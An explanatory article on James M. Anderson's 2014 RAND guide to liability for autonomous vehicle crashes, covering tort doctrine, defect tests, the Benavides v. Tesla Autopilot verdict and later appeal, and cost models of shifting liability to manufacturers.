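# James M. Anderson and the RAND guide on liability for autonomous vehicle crashes

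## Who pays for a car crash today, and why would automation change that?

James M. Anderson is an American lawyer and researcher who directs the RAND Institute for Civil Justice, the arm of the nonprofit RAND Corporation that studies courts, compensation and insurance. He is the lead author of *Autonomous Vehicle Technology: A Guide for Policymakers*, which he wrote with five colleagues and RAND published in January 2014. The guide covers cars that do some or all of the driving themselves. Its central claim about liability is that automation will shift the cost of crashes from drivers to manufacturers, and that manufacturers who expect this may hold back technology that would save lives. Who pays for crashes now depends partly on the law and partly on routine insurance practice.

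Before joining RAND, Anderson spent ten years as a federal defender in death penalty cases, according to TalksOnLaw's *Driverless Cars*, the written summary of a 2022 interview with him. In the guide's acknowledgments, he traces his interest in traffic safety to *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) by Guido Calabresi, a legal scholar and later judge who helped bring economics into accident law.

The guide grew out of *Liability and Regulation of Autonomous Vehicle Technologies* (Kalra, Anderson and Wachs, 2009), a study of how existing law would treat crashes involving automated cars, written for a University of California research programme and the state's transportation department. The guide repeats much of the study's analysis of drivers nearly word for word, but with slightly more caution. For example, the 2009 claim that fewer crashes "will" reduce insurance costs became "will likely" in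 2014.

RAND paid for the new work itself. The team reviewed the literature and interviewed 30 stakeholders for about an hour each between 28 January and 2 October 2013. An industry association executive told them, "OEMs [carmakers] will not shut up about liability." The guide's list of interviewees includes lawyers for carmakers but no lawyers for injured people and no consumer groups, so its account of how much liability matters comes mostly from those who would pay.

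RAND soon replaced the first version with one that corrected errors about state laws, none of which affected the findings. Anderson, Kalra and colleagues (2016) reissued *Autonomous Vehicle Technology* under the same title and ISBN. The liability chapter probably did not change, since Stanley, Grisé and Anderson (2020), in *Autonomous Vehicles and the Future of Auto Insurance*, cite the 2016 discussion of product liability at pages 118 to 126, the same pages as in the 2014 text. The legal predictions are therefore best read as predictions from 2013.

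### Levels of automation

How far the law has to change depends on how much of the driving the car does. The guide used a 0-to-4 scale from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. NHTSA has since adopted the 0-to-5 scale of SAE International, an engineering body.

| Level | The guide's scale (NHTSA, 2013) | Today's scale (SAE) |
|---|---|---|
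| 0 | The driver does everything | The driver does everything, apart from momentary help such as emergency braking |
| 1 | One or more functions work automatically, each on its own | The car does one task, such as keeping its lane |
| 2 | Two or more functions work together; the driver watches the road | The car steers and controls speed; the driver watches the road |
| 3 | The car drives in certain conditions; the driver takes over after a comfortable interval | The driver may disengage but must take over on short notice |
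| 4 | The car drives for the entire trip, with or without people aboard | The car does all the driving in certain circumstances |
| 5 | No such level | The car does all the driving in all circumstances |

The guide's Level 4 roughly covers SAE Levels 4 and 5. A driverless taxi that can work only in certain cities and weather is Level 4 on today's SAE scale, however well it drives there. Engineers call those limits its operational design domain. The guide applies "autonomous" to the whole range of technology, but the word's meaning has since narrowed, and Stanley and colleagues use it only for SAE Levels 4 and 5.

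### The law of an ordinary crash

American crash law is mainly state law. It combines tort law, under which an injured person can claim compensation from whoever wronged them, with rules that require drivers to carry insurance. A claim usually rests on negligence, meaning harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. Negligence has four elements: the driver owed the victim a duty of care, the driver breached it, the breach caused the harm, and the victim suffered an injury. In the guide's example, a man who is too lazy to fix his defective brakes and then hits a pedestrian is probably negligent.

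"Reasonable" is a vague word, and Kalra and colleagues turn to the best-known attempt to sharpen it, a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in a 1947 case, *United States v. Carroll Towing*. A person who omits a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the burden, or cost, of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss. Suppose the bad brakes carry a 50 percent chance of a $10,000 injury. Then P × L is $5,000, and the driver is negligent if the repair would have cost less than that. Anderson himself argued in a 2007 article that such reasoning has no determinate answer until someone decides which costs and benefits belong in the sum. With a set of brakes that is easy enough. With software that prevents some crashes and causes others it is not.

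Under strict liability, a defendant pays for harm even after taking every reasonable precaution. Drivers rarely face strict liability, which courts reserve for "abnormally dangerous" activities on the theory that people who do highly unusual things know the risks best and should bear the cost. To decide whether an activity qualifies, courts consider factors such as how great the risk is, whether reasonable care could remove it, and how common the activity is. Ordinary crash claims also rarely involve product liability, which holds makers and sellers responsible for harm caused by defective products.

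Twelve states had a different system, no-fault insurance, when the guide appeared. Under no-fault, crash victims claim from their own insurer no matter who caused the crash, and can sue the other driver only if their injuries pass a threshold. Some states set the threshold as a sum of money, often $5,000. Others list the kinds of injury that qualify. In Pennsylvania, for example, drivers who accept the limit on lawsuits can sue only over death, serious impairment of a body function or permanent serious disfigurement.

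Very little of this doctrine comes up after a typical crash. Insurance adjusters, the employees who decide what an insurer will pay, settle claims using informal rules. One rule is that a driver who runs into the back of another car is at fault, so the adjuster doesn't need to ask how carefully that driver was driving or what a reasonable person would have done. If the two insurers disagree, they normally go to arbitration.

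### What the guide predicted for drivers

Anderson and his co-authors expected the driver's legal position to improve. Human error causes the vast majority of crashes, so cars that leave less room for error should crash less, and insurance should become cheaper. They noted that insurers in Europe already took 20 percent off the premium for cars with lane keeping and adaptive cruise control (a system that adjusts speed to the car ahead), though it was unclear whether manufacturers were subsidising the discount. If crashes became rare enough, separate car insurance might disappear, and health and home insurance would cover the remaining crashes, as they do for bicycle accidents. They thought this unlikely in the near term.

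The cost of each crash is the doubtful part of the prediction. One technology executive warned the team that repairing a fender with a sensor in it might cost $5,000. Anderson later made a similar point in his TalksOnLaw interview. He said that automatic emergency braking has reduced crashes, but sensors in bumpers have made repairs more expensive, so total claims will not necessarily fall.

The second change concerns blame. Blaming the driver is a convention, since one could as easily blame the manufacturer for selling cars that go faster than 20 miles an hour. The guide argues that this convention will weaken roughly in proportion to how much the car appears to control. A system that only warns of lane drift leaves the driver responsible. But if a car runs into the one ahead while its driver is properly using an autopilot, "it seems odd to argue that the driver was at fault". The victim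 may then be able to sue only the manufacturer. Such lawsuits cost more and take longer, which is one reason the team thought no-fault insurance might become more attractive.

Much depends on what counts as "proper." At Level 2 the driver must watch the road at all times, so a driver who looks away is still easy to blame. Fault is less clear at Level 3, because the driver may disengage but must be ready to take over, and the SAE definition does not specify how quickly. Anderson doubts that people can do this. He told TalksOnLaw that people are very bad at supervising a system that hardly ever needs them but, when it does, needs them within a split second. Even trained engineers at Google's self-driving project came to rely on the cars completely after being specifically warned not to. A jury might see such reliance as either understandable or careless.

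Automation might also change the pattern of crashes, eliminating most minor collisions and leaving a small number of very serious ones, perhaps because cars would travel faster and closer together, and one programming error might affect many cars at once. Insurers can price common small losses much more easily than rare large ones, so this change would reduce the savings on premiums. In the interview, Anderson said that car insurance works because a crash in Tennessee has no bearing on whether one happens in Seattle, and that a shared software bug or a skilled hacker would break that independence.

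The guide also anticipates a new kind of crash. If most cars brake for pedestrians, people may start stepping into the road as confidently as they put an arm between closing elevator doors, and then be hit by one of the few models that does not stop. Compensating the pedestrian would push manufacturers to adopt the feature everywhere, but it would also give pedestrians less reason to look. The guide leaves the question of compensation to what people come to regard as reasonable on the roads.

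Anderson and his colleagues were more confident that courts would not treat the use of these cars as abnormally dangerous. They expected the technology to arrive in stages, first as help for the driver, which would give judges and the public time to get used to it. A hobbyist who built a self-driving car at home and took it onto public roads too early might well face strict liability. Their argument depends on gradual arrival, so it is weaker for a car introduced without a driver from the start.

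The guide therefore concludes that driver liability will not hold the technology back. Buyers of automated cars get a lower chance of a crash and probably a lower premium, and insurers get fewer claims, so both have reason to welcome the technology. The interviews only partly support this. A developer of autonomous vehicles told the team that insurance was not an inhibitor but probably not an accelerator either, which fits the claim that liability will not put buyers off but gives less support to the stronger claim that insurance savings will attract them.

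### Theory against practice

The manufacturer does not automatically become liable when the driver is not to blame. Stanley and colleagues, with Anderson as third author, found that the three main purposes of tort law (deterrence, corrective justice and compensation) favour shifting liability to the manufacturer.

For deterrence, they rely on Calabresi's idea of the "cheapest cost avoider", which says the law should generally place liability on whoever can reduce the net cost of accidents at the lowest cost. With a conventional car, that appears to be the driver, who chooses the speed and route and decides whether to pay attention. But Calabresi suggested as early as 1970 that it might be the manufacturer, because the manufacturer determines the car's top speed, shape and weight. At SAE Levels 4 and 5, the deterrence argument for holding the driver liable largely fails, because someone with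 no control over how the car drives can't respond to the threat of a lawsuit by driving more safely.

A standard objection, from the economist Ronald Coase, is that if bargaining cost nothing, it would not matter whom the law made liable, because drivers who bore the liability would pay extra for safer cars and manufacturers would build them. Stanley and colleagues call the assumption of free bargaining heroic. The TalksOnLaw interviewer also pointed out that ordinary buyers have no good way to compare one company's driving software with another's, and Anderson agreed that the consumer is probably not the cheapest cost avoider.

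Corrective justice concerns who has a moral duty to repair the wrong, and a person who reasonably relied on the car has done nothing obviously wrong. The compensation argument is that manufacturers can absorb the cost of a serious injury, while many drivers' policies pay far less than the medical bills. A taxi fleet operator that sends cars out in weather they were not designed for may be the "cheapest cost avoider," the party able to prevent a crash at the lowest cost. Operators also generally carry more insurance than individuals. Stanley and colleagues present all this as a forecast of what courts will do, not as advice to them.

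In practice, an insurer may pay a claim without a legal inquiry into fault, as Anderson found when he had a minor crash after law school. He called his insurer ready to depose witnesses and subpoena records of the traffic lights' timing, but the adjuster politely offered him a cheque for the $200 of damage.

Insurers can settle claims that way because they have the staff for it. The United States has more than 6.3 million police-reported crashes in a typical year, and manufacturers have no network of adjusters, no arrangements with body shops and no experience of fifty state insurance regimes. Someone who sued a carmaker over a dented door would need expert witnesses to prove a defect, and they would cost far more than the door. Stanley and colleagues therefore expect the shift to be gradual, and most of the American experts they interviewed thought existing insurance could adapt. An insurers'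 trade association and the insurer Travelers helped pay for the study, which is a reason for some caution about that optimism, but the number of small claims is a problem for manufacturers regardless of who funded the research.

Liability could still shift to manufacturers without most motorists noticing. An insurer that has paid a claim can often seek the money from another party it considers responsible, a step lawyers call subrogation. A crash victim would deal with an insurance adjuster as before, and the insurer would then pursue the manufacturer. If enough insurers did this, insurance might become cheaper and cars more expensive. But the insurer would have to show that the manufacturer was legally at fault, and the rule about rear-end collisions would not help it do so.

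## On what grounds could a manufacturer be held liable?

An insurer or a victim who wants money from a carmaker usually has to prove that the car was defective. Product-liability law, a mixture of tort and contract law, defines what counts as a defect and varies by state. Many states have borrowed parts of it from the restatements of the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars that tries to organize judge-made law. A restatement is binding on a court only after that court adopts it.

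### Why strict liability is less strict than it sounds

Section 402A of the Second Restatement of Torts, from the 1960s, makes a commercial seller liable for physical harm from a product in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous to the user". The seller is liable even if it took "all possible care" and the injured user bought nothing from it. The American Law Institute expressed no opinion on whether the rule also protects bystanders. The RAND guide's liability chapter, *Liability Implications of Autonomous Vehicle Technology*, reports that all but five states had adopted strict product liability in some form, and that the other five often reached similar results through warranty law.

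Supporters of the rule argued that manufacturers could spread the cost of injuries across all their customers by raising prices. Taken to its limit, that argument would make a carmaker liable for every injury its cars cause. Courts have not gone that far, mainly because the rule covers only products that are "unreasonably" dangerous. To decide whether a danger is unreasonable, a court usually examines the manufacturer's choices, much as it would in a negligence case.

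The Institute made this explicit in section 2 of the Third Restatement (1998). It kept strict liability for products that were not built as designed. But a design is defective only if a reasonable alternative design could have reduced the foreseeable risks, and if leaving it out made the product "not reasonably safe". Under the official comments, courts should judge the design by what people could have known when the manufacturer sold the product.

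### Three kinds of defect

A manufacturing defect is a departure from the manufacturer's own specification, such as brittle steel in one wheel or a cable accidentally cut on the assembly line. The manufacturer has few defences and usually loses. Anderson and his co-authors nevertheless expected few lawsuits over such defects, because factories were making fewer of these mistakes. The exception they saw was a system that depended on a fault-prone sensor. Software strengthens their forecast, because every car with the same version runs the same code, so a programming mistake is normally a design defect rather than a manufacturing defect.

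They expected more trouble over design defects. Plaintiffs in car cases have often alleged poor crashworthiness, meaning that the vehicle protected its occupants badly in a crash. As cars get better at avoiding crashes, disputes will focus more on what the car did before the crash. Courts have two main tests for design defect claims.

Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than ordinary buyers would assume, as long as they use it as intended or in some other way the manufacturer could reasonably foresee. According to the comments to section 402A, sugar passes because everyone knows what it is, even though it is deadly to diabetics. Few people know what a car's driving software can do, and if the public expects too much of it, a jury could find defects in a system that works as well as its engineers intended. The guide therefore advised manufacturers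 to manage consumers' expectations. It also noted that many states had abandoned the test as unworkable.

Under the cost-benefit test, also called risk-utility, a court weighs the risks of a design against its usefulness. States differ on which factors count. In states that follow the Third Restatement, the plaintiff must also identify a better design that the manufacturer could reasonably have used.

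The third kind of defect is a failure to warn of a hidden danger. Manufacturers don't have to warn of obvious ones. Anderson and his coauthors predicted substantial litigation over warnings, and imagined a driver who uses a laptop while the car keeps its lane and following distance. She could argue that a warning would have cost almost nothing. The manufacturer could reply that it can't anticipate every foolish act and that the manual explained the system's limits. They added that internet-connected cars might increase the duty to warn, since a manufacturer can message every affected car at once and can see from the data how people are using them.

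### The 70 percent system

Anderson and his colleagues thought carmakers might do well under a cost-benefit test that counted all the crashes their technology prevented. To show why courts might hesitate to count them, they described a system that prevents 70 percent of crashes, when more work would have produced one that prevents 90 percent. Someone is then injured in a crash that the better system would have prevented. Selling the 70 percent system is better for society than selling nothing, but the 90 percent system would be better still.

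To use invented numbers, suppose 1,000 crashes a year would happen without any system, and the manufacturer's system prevents 700 of them. The manufacturer would count those 700. The victim would call them irrelevant and weigh the 200 more that a better system would have prevented against the cost of the extra work.

If the extra work had taken two years, waiting would have meant 1,400 more crashes, and the better system, with 200 fewer crashes a year, would need seven years to make up for them. On these figures the manufacturer has a fair point about the harm from delay, and a court that refused to consider it might encourage the next manufacturer to release nothing at all. But the argument holds only if the manufacturer had to choose between releasing the system early and improving it. A manufacturer that can update its cars over the internet can often do both, so the delay would excuse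 it only for the first two years.

The manufacturer's way of counting is harder to defend when a better design is already available. The guide describes a choice between two systems, one much safer and only slightly more expensive. Suppose the safer one costs $50 more per car, or $5 million for 100,000 cars, and prevents 200 additional crashes that would have cost $100,000 each, or $20 million in total. By Learned Hand's formula, a manufacturer that rejects the safer system is negligent. If the court instead counts the 700 crashes that the cheaper system prevents, that system passes easily. The manufacturer then pays nothing whichever system it chose, so liability gives it no reason to spend the $5 million.

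For both problems, the guide refers readers to Anderson's 2007 article on what to include in the calculation, which also covers how tort law balances short-run against long-run safety. The example supports his argument, because the manufacturer is defending its decision to sell the system at all while the victim is attacking its decision to stop at 70 percent, and neither has made an arithmetical mistake. The guide also cites the article for the view that the "reasonable person" standard favours the status quo, which disadvantages any new technology that causes unfamiliar kinds of crashes.

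### Better than the average driver?

The liability chapter leaves the question of which costs and benefits to count to further research. In the final chapter, though, Anderson and his co-authors recommend that policymakers permit and encourage the technology once it is "superior to average human drivers", and that courts compare its expected costs with those of a conventional car. They contrast this with demanding near perfection, which could keep a car off the road even though it would save lives.

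The benchmark is sensible for deciding whether to allow these cars, but it fits badly with section 2 of the Third Restatement, under which a court compares one design with another. A car could crash half as often as the average driver and still lack a cheap feature that would have saved the plaintiff. Under section 2, the missing feature can make the manufacturer liable, however badly people drive. The benchmark also leaves the guide's own problem unsolved, since a 70 percent system and a 90 percent system may both be safer than a human driver.

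The authors hoped that their principle would help judges decide whether a "particular design decision was reasonable". But many design decisions have no human equivalent, so comparing a system with the average driver doesn't help decide which roads it should refuse to work on or how soon it should sound an alarm. Where no better design existed, section 2 already protects the manufacturer. The benchmark might be more useful in states with a consumer-expectation test, where a jury could decide that buyers expect a car to drive at least as well as a competent person. The authors concede that applying the benchmark would take considerable judgment, because a car may be better than people in one respect and worse in another.

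### Drivers who stop watching

The comparison is especially awkward for cars that still need a human to supervise them. The guide predicted lawsuits over how such cars monitor their drivers, because people tend to stop paying attention when they are not actively driving. It warned that lane keeping and adaptive cruise control might together cause more over-reliance than either would alone. It also predicted that carmakers would keep insisting that the driver is responsible, even after the technology no longer needed one, partly to limit their own liability.

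That insistence is only a partial defence, because both design tests take account of foreseeable behaviour. A manufacturer that knows its drivers look away can foresee that some will crash.

### Benavides v. Tesla

The main test of these arguments so far is a Florida case about a car that combined those two features under the name Autopilot. George McGee's 2019 Tesla Model S was a Level 2 car, so he had to watch the road the whole time. The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida sets out the facts, most of which the two sides accepted.

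On 25 April 2019 McGee was driving using Autopilot on a two-lane road in Key Largo. The system limited the car to 45 miles an hour there, but he pressed the accelerator and reached 62. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car detected a stop sign, the end of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but it sounded no alarm and did not brake. The car went through the junction and hit the Tahoe, which struck two people standing nearby, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee told the emergency operator, "Oh my God, I wasn't looking".

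Benavides Leon's estate and Angulo sued Tesla. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes their suit as the first such case in which the victim was a third party. Tesla could blame McGee for ignoring its warnings, but not the two victims, who were beside a parked car.

Fortune (2025) reported that Judge Beth Bloom dismissed the claims of defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation in June 2025. The dismissal of the manufacturing claim fits the guide's forecast about manufacturing defects. She sent the claims about design and warnings to a jury. A judge must read the evidence in the plaintiffs' favour at that stage, so her order shows only what a jury could reasonably find.

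The plaintiffs mainly criticized Autopilot's design for working on roads it was not meant for and for doing too little to keep drivers attentive. Their experts said that by 2019 Cadillac's Super Cruise already operated only on its intended roads. This compares one design with another, as the Third Restatement calls for, rather than with the average human driver. Tesla's own data also helped the plaintiffs by showing that McGee had collected 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving in three months of ownership. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into Park and back into Drive, and turning Autopilot on again. Tesla had recorded this misuse but had not significantly restricted his use of the system.

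Tesla argued that McGee alone caused the crash. He admitted that he could have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, and the plaintiffs' experts accepted that he might have been on his phone even in a car without Autopilot. Judge Bloom replied that an injury can have several legal causes, as long as each is substantial. McGee had testified that he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes, and a jury could conclude that the design had made him complacent.

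The argument over warnings closely followed the guide's laptop example. Tesla said everyone knows that driving without looking is dangerous. The judge thought the relevant danger was relying on Autopilot to prevent a collision, which was less obvious. She treated the messages on the car's screen as instructions rather than warnings, because they did not mention injury or death. The owner's manual did mention them, but McGee hadn't read it. Under Florida law, that would ordinarily defeat the claim. But the manual was only electronic, and an expert said drivers would find its warnings hard to reach, so a jury could blame Tesla for McGee's never having seen them.

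The guide predicted that manufacturers would probably understate their systems' abilities in advertising. That prediction looks poor given that Tesla had aired a commercial describing the person in the driver's seat as "only there for legal reasons". There is no evidence that McGee saw the commercial, but it still counted because the test for an obvious danger depends on what a reasonable person would think.

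In August 2025 the jury found Tesla liable. It assigned 67 percent of the fault to McGee and 33 percent to Tesla, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025). *Latest Verdict Against Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturer Will Embolden Plaintiffs with Similar Claims* (2025), by the law firm Clyde & Co, reports $129 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish. Tesla owes its third of the compensation, about $43 million, and all of the punitive damages, which make up more than four-fifths of its total of roughly $243 million.

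The case concerns driver assistance. With a driverless car, the claims about warnings and inattention would largely disappear, and the dispute would be about whether better software would have avoided the crash, as with the 70 percent system. There would also be no driver to take two-thirds of the blame, so the manufacturer would have nobody to share the cost with.

### The appeal and the settlements

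After the verdict, Tesla asked the judge to set it aside, arguing that the car had no defect, that McGee was the sole cause and that the company had no duty to warn. In its motion, as quoted by Newsio (2025), Tesla argued that a safety feature might encourage a few reckless drivers but would make far more people safer. The guide had predicted that manufacturers would defend themselves by pointing to overall benefits. That argument does not rebut the complaint that Tesla could have kept most of those benefits while restricting where Autopilot worked. Judge Bloom rejected the request in February 2026, saying that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

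Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. Business groups and an insurers' association support it in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). They argue that ordinary buyers in 2019 did not expect a car to limit where Autopilot worked, watch them through a camera or brake for objects outside its lane. But the consumer-expectation test concerns how safely a product performs, and a buyer can expect a car not to hit a parked vehicle without having a view about cameras. Their cost-benefit argument is stronger, at least on braking. A car that brakes for objects outside its lane will sometimes brake unnecessarily, and the car behind may hit it. That objection is much weaker against limiting the roads on which Autopilot works.

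The punitive damages may be more vulnerable. The Chamber argues in its brief that Florida law does not allow them against a manufacturer that met industry standards, and that an award almost five times Tesla's share of the compensation is unconstitutional. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) adds that the jury held the driver primarily responsible. Before the trial, Judge Bloom wrote that a reasonable jury could find "reckless disregard of human life".

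Tesla also relies on a pre-trial agreement that it says caps punitive damages at three times compensatory damages, according to Electrek. The cap would be about $128 million if it is based on Tesla's own share of the compensatory damages, but it would not reduce the award if it is based on the full $129 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) listed the appeal as pending in the summer of 2026, and no report of a ruling had appeared by early December.

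Tesla has settled other cases before trial. In 2023, a Model Y using the company's Full Self-Driving system killed Johna Story, 71, who was directing traffic around an earlier crash on an Arizona highway. Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (2026) reported that settlement in July. Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* reported another in September, over a Model S that hit a fire truck in California in 2023 and killed its driver, Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez. The judge in that case had already called the name "Autopilot" "plausibly misleading" and cleared the way for a trial. The terms of both settlements are secret, so other manufacturers cannot use them to estimate the cost of such a crash.

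## Could liability keep safer cars off the road?

A manufacturer may have to decide whether to sell a car without being able to predict what a crash will cost. Anderson and his co-authors wrote in the RAND guide that liability law "may well lead to inefficient delays" in that decision. Such delays would cause some of the injuries that liability law is partly meant to prevent, because people would keep driving more dangerous cars in the meantime.

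### How the argument runs

A company that makes self-driving cars could make the roads much safer and still see its own legal bills rise, because the blame for crashes would shift from drivers to manufacturers. Marchant and Lindor (2012), in *The Coming Collision Between Autonomous Vehicles and the Liability System*, cite a federal study of 5,471 crashes. The driver was the main cause of 5,096 of them and the vehicle of 130. A car that drives itself should prevent many of those 5,096. In the crashes that remain, there is no driver to blame, so the manufacturer is the obvious one for the victim to sue.

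The manufacturer might accept those bills if customers paid it for all the good the car does, but they won't, because much of the benefit goes to other people. The manufacturer collects nothing from a pedestrian the car avoids hitting, or from commuters who get home sooner because there was no crash on the highway. Such benefits, which economists call positive externalities, are probably a smaller problem for crashes than for congestion. A driver who injured that pedestrian would often have had to compensate her, so liability insurance already turns part of her safety into a lower premium for the car's owner.

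The manufacturer can then hold the technology back or charge more for it. In *Automated Driving and Product Liability* (2017), the law professor Bryant Walker Smith separates two reasons it might do so, exposure and uncertainty. Exposure is the amount a company will have to pay, and a company that knows this amount can add it to the price. Uncertainty is not knowing the amount, which may lead a company to wait or to charge enough to cover the worst case. Anderson and his colleagues noticed a catch-22 in which only lawsuits can settle how much manufacturers owe, but there will be no lawsuits until someone sells the cars.

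Their liability chapter opens with a gloomier version, quoting Marchant and Lindor as saying that the technology is "potentially doomed" if there are enough cases. The quotation omits the word "such" before "cases", so it leaves out their reason. In the original article, "such cases" are those in which a car crashes in circumstances its designers did not foresee, and the victim's expert then points to a small change that would have prevented the crash. The change seems inexpensive compared with a death, so the manufacturer nearly always loses. The same thing can happen after the next crash, with a different small change, however safe the cars are on average.

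Marchant and Lindor doubt that juries can ignore anything learned after the sale, as the law requires, and they may be right. But the technology would be "doomed" only if the remaining crashes were numerous or expensive enough, and Marchant and Lindor don't estimate their number or cost.

### The air-bag precedent

The guide uses the air bag as its historical evidence. Inventors patented it in the early 1950s, and the technology was reasonably mature by the early 1970s. NHTSA tried to require air bags that decade, but most carmakers fought the requirement. They did not believe safety features would sell, they did not fully trust the sensors, and they feared lawsuits whenever a bag failed to inflate. Federal rules did not require air bags in every new car until 1999. Anderson and his co-authors think air bags might have prevented thousands of deaths in the meantime.

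The fear of lawsuits had some basis. Marchant and Lindor describe a Texas case in which a passenger-side air bag failed to inflate in a collision with a large truck. No regulation required that air bag at the time, but the jury found it defective and awarded the injured woman and her family $18.5 million. But people also sued carmakers for leaving air bags out, so delaying them did not fully protect carmakers.

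It is hard to tell how much liability contributed to the delay, since carmakers had other reasons to resist air bags. The guide follows a 2004 account by Jameson Wetmore, who gives three reasons why millions of cars had air bags by 1990. Two of them, that the bags had become more reliable and that buyers had begun to care about safety, don't have much to do with liability. The third, which does, is that carmakers no longer had to present the bags as a replacement for seat belts, so passengers kept some of the responsibility.

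The early air bags were also worse than their supporters thought. In 1977 NHTSA expected them to save about 9,000 lives a year. It later credited them with saving 8,369 lives in the 14 years to 2001, although many cars on the road in those years had no air bags. It also found that air bags had killed 291 people between 1990 and July 2008, mainly because they had to inflate hard enough to protect an unbelted adult man. An earlier mandate would probably have saved lives overall, but it would have put more of those bags in front of children.

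### Brakes that work 80 percent of the time

To show how the same thing could happen again, the guide describes an automatic braking system that prevents 80 percent of crashes. In the other 20 percent it fails, and the crash happens as it would have in an ordinary car. Anderson and his colleagues thought the victims of those crashes could plausibly claim a manufacturing defect, because the product "did not work as designed". A manufacturer that expected to pay for those crashes might leave the system out, and then all the crashes would happen.

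"Manufacturing defect" looks like the wrong label, because it means a departure from the manufacturer's own specification. If every car has the same sensors and software, and 80 percent is the best that design can do, a car that fails to brake in one of the hard cases is performing to specification. Villasenor (2014), in a paper for the Washington think tank Brookings, gives a clearer example, in which a company accidentally ships one car with prototype braking software that has a flaw its other cars don't have. A victim might reply that the intended design was a car that stops for obstacles, so any failure to stop departs from it. But that reading would turn nearly every design defect into a manufacturing defect, and courts would have no reason to distinguish them.

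The type of defect matters because the manufacturer would owe money for every failure if each one were a manufacturing defect. For a design defect, the Third Restatement protects the manufacturer when nobody could have built a better system at a reasonable price. There was also a driver who failed to brake, and the victim will first seek money from that driver's insurer.

So the example exaggerates the manufacturer's exposure, though perhaps by less than the doctrine suggests, because a jury may never hear the 80 percent figure. Marchant and Lindor report that judges in lawsuits over all-terrain vehicles generally excluded evidence that the vehicles were safer than snowmobiles or motorcycles. In the 1990s, General Motors was allowed to argue that its pickups were safe overall, despite fuel tanks mounted outside the frame, but juries were mostly unpersuaded.

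### Passing the cost on

In the worst case, the manufacturer has to pay for every crash that automatic braking doesn't prevent. To use invented numbers, suppose 10,000 cars have 100 crashes a year, costing $100,000 each. The total is $10 million, or $1,000 per car, which the owners pay through their insurance premiums. If automatic braking then prevents 80 of the crashes, the manufacturer pays $2 million for the other 20, or $200 per car.

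In the manufacturer's accounts, the brakes have created a new cost of $2 million a year. The $10 million saving is in the insurers' accounts. But if the manufacturer charges each owner an extra $200 a year and premiums fall by $1,000, the owners are $800 better off and have every reason to pay. Their gain disappears only if a product-liability suit costs five times as much per crash as an ordinary claim, since 20 crashes at $500,000 each come to the original $10 million. More generally, if a system prevents a share *r* of crashes, and each remaining crash costs *k* times as much as before, owners gain as long as

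k × (1 − r) < 1

For a system that prevents half of all crashes, *k* has to stay below 2. For one that prevents 10 percent, which could still save many lives according to the guide, the limit is about 1.1. A shift in liability therefore discourages modest improvements most. But modest improvements usually leave a driver in charge, and the driver keeps most of the liability.

The example also assumes that the braking system is free, that insurers pass on the whole saving, and that buyers notice it. If the manufacturer must recover ten years of costs when it sells the car, the price rises by $2,000 at once, while buyers save on premiums year by year. Marchant and Lindor argue that people give too little weight to future reductions in risk and will therefore buy too few of these cars.

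Averages also obscure the effect of a rare, very large verdict. An award of roughly $243 million, as in *Benavides v. Tesla*, would come to $24,300 per car for a company with 10,000 cars on the road and $243 per car for a company with a million. A large carmaker could pay that itself, but a start-up would need insurance.

Anderson and his co-authors give much the same reply to their own argument in the guide's final chapter. If liability moves to carmakers, they write, buyers will in effect get crash insurance from the carmaker as part of the car's price, and carmakers can insure themselves. They conclude that it is "not clear that liability concerns justify any intervention at this point", a much weaker position than the warning in their liability chapter.

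They also allowed that delay might be "perfectly appropriate" for fully autonomous cars, because it is so difficult to prove them reliable. They worried more about technology that helps some of the time and otherwise does no harm. One example is automatic braking, which Volvo and Mercedes-Benz were already selling. Villasenor's Brookings paper cites insurance data from 2012 in which Volvo's system was associated with 33 percent fewer injury liability claims on one model and 18 percent fewer on another. The companies sold these systems even though those reductions are far below 80 percent.

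### How large would the bill be?

Smith tried a similar calculation for the whole country. He imagined that every American car drove itself and that the industry paid for 54 percent of all the harm done by crashes, including pain and suffering. He then estimated how much that would add to the cost of a car, depending on how much automation reduced crash costs. He called the results extremely rough.

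| Reduction in crash costs | Cost per new car, if only new buyers pay | Cost per car per year, if all owners pay | Yearly cost after subtracting today's liability premium ($520) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $30,000 | $2,000 | $1,500 |
| 20 percent | $24,000 | $1,600 | $1,100 |
| 50 percent | $15,000 | $1,000 | $500 |
| 80 percent | $6,000 | $400 | −$100 |

Smith writes that the industry would bear "a bigger slice of a smaller pie". On his figures, owners come out ahead only if automation removes about three-quarters of crash costs. This high threshold comes mostly from the assumption that the industry would pay out nearly four times what drivers now spend on liability insurance (*k* is almost 4 in the formula above). Smith notes that counting only economic losses would cut his estimates to a third. The break-even point would then fall to about 23 percent.

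The costs in the first column are so high because each year's buyers would pay for the crashes of every car on the road. A taxi fleet that charges by the mile can spread the cost over all its trips and change its prices as it learns what crashes cost. On Smith's figures, the cost is between 3 and 17 cents a mile. This makes fleets a sensible way to introduce driverless cars while liability is uncertain.

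Villasenor is less worried about liability than Smith. He argues in the Brookings paper that courts have been adapting product-liability law to new technologies for half a century, so nobody needs to settle the questions before the cars go on sale. His example is electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid. NHTSA estimated that it saved more than 2,200 lives between 2008 and 2010, and it raised no legal questions that courts could not handle. This is a good answer to the worry about uncertainty, at least in the long run, but it does not address exposure, because a court can resolve a new question competently and still order the manufacturer to pay very large damages.

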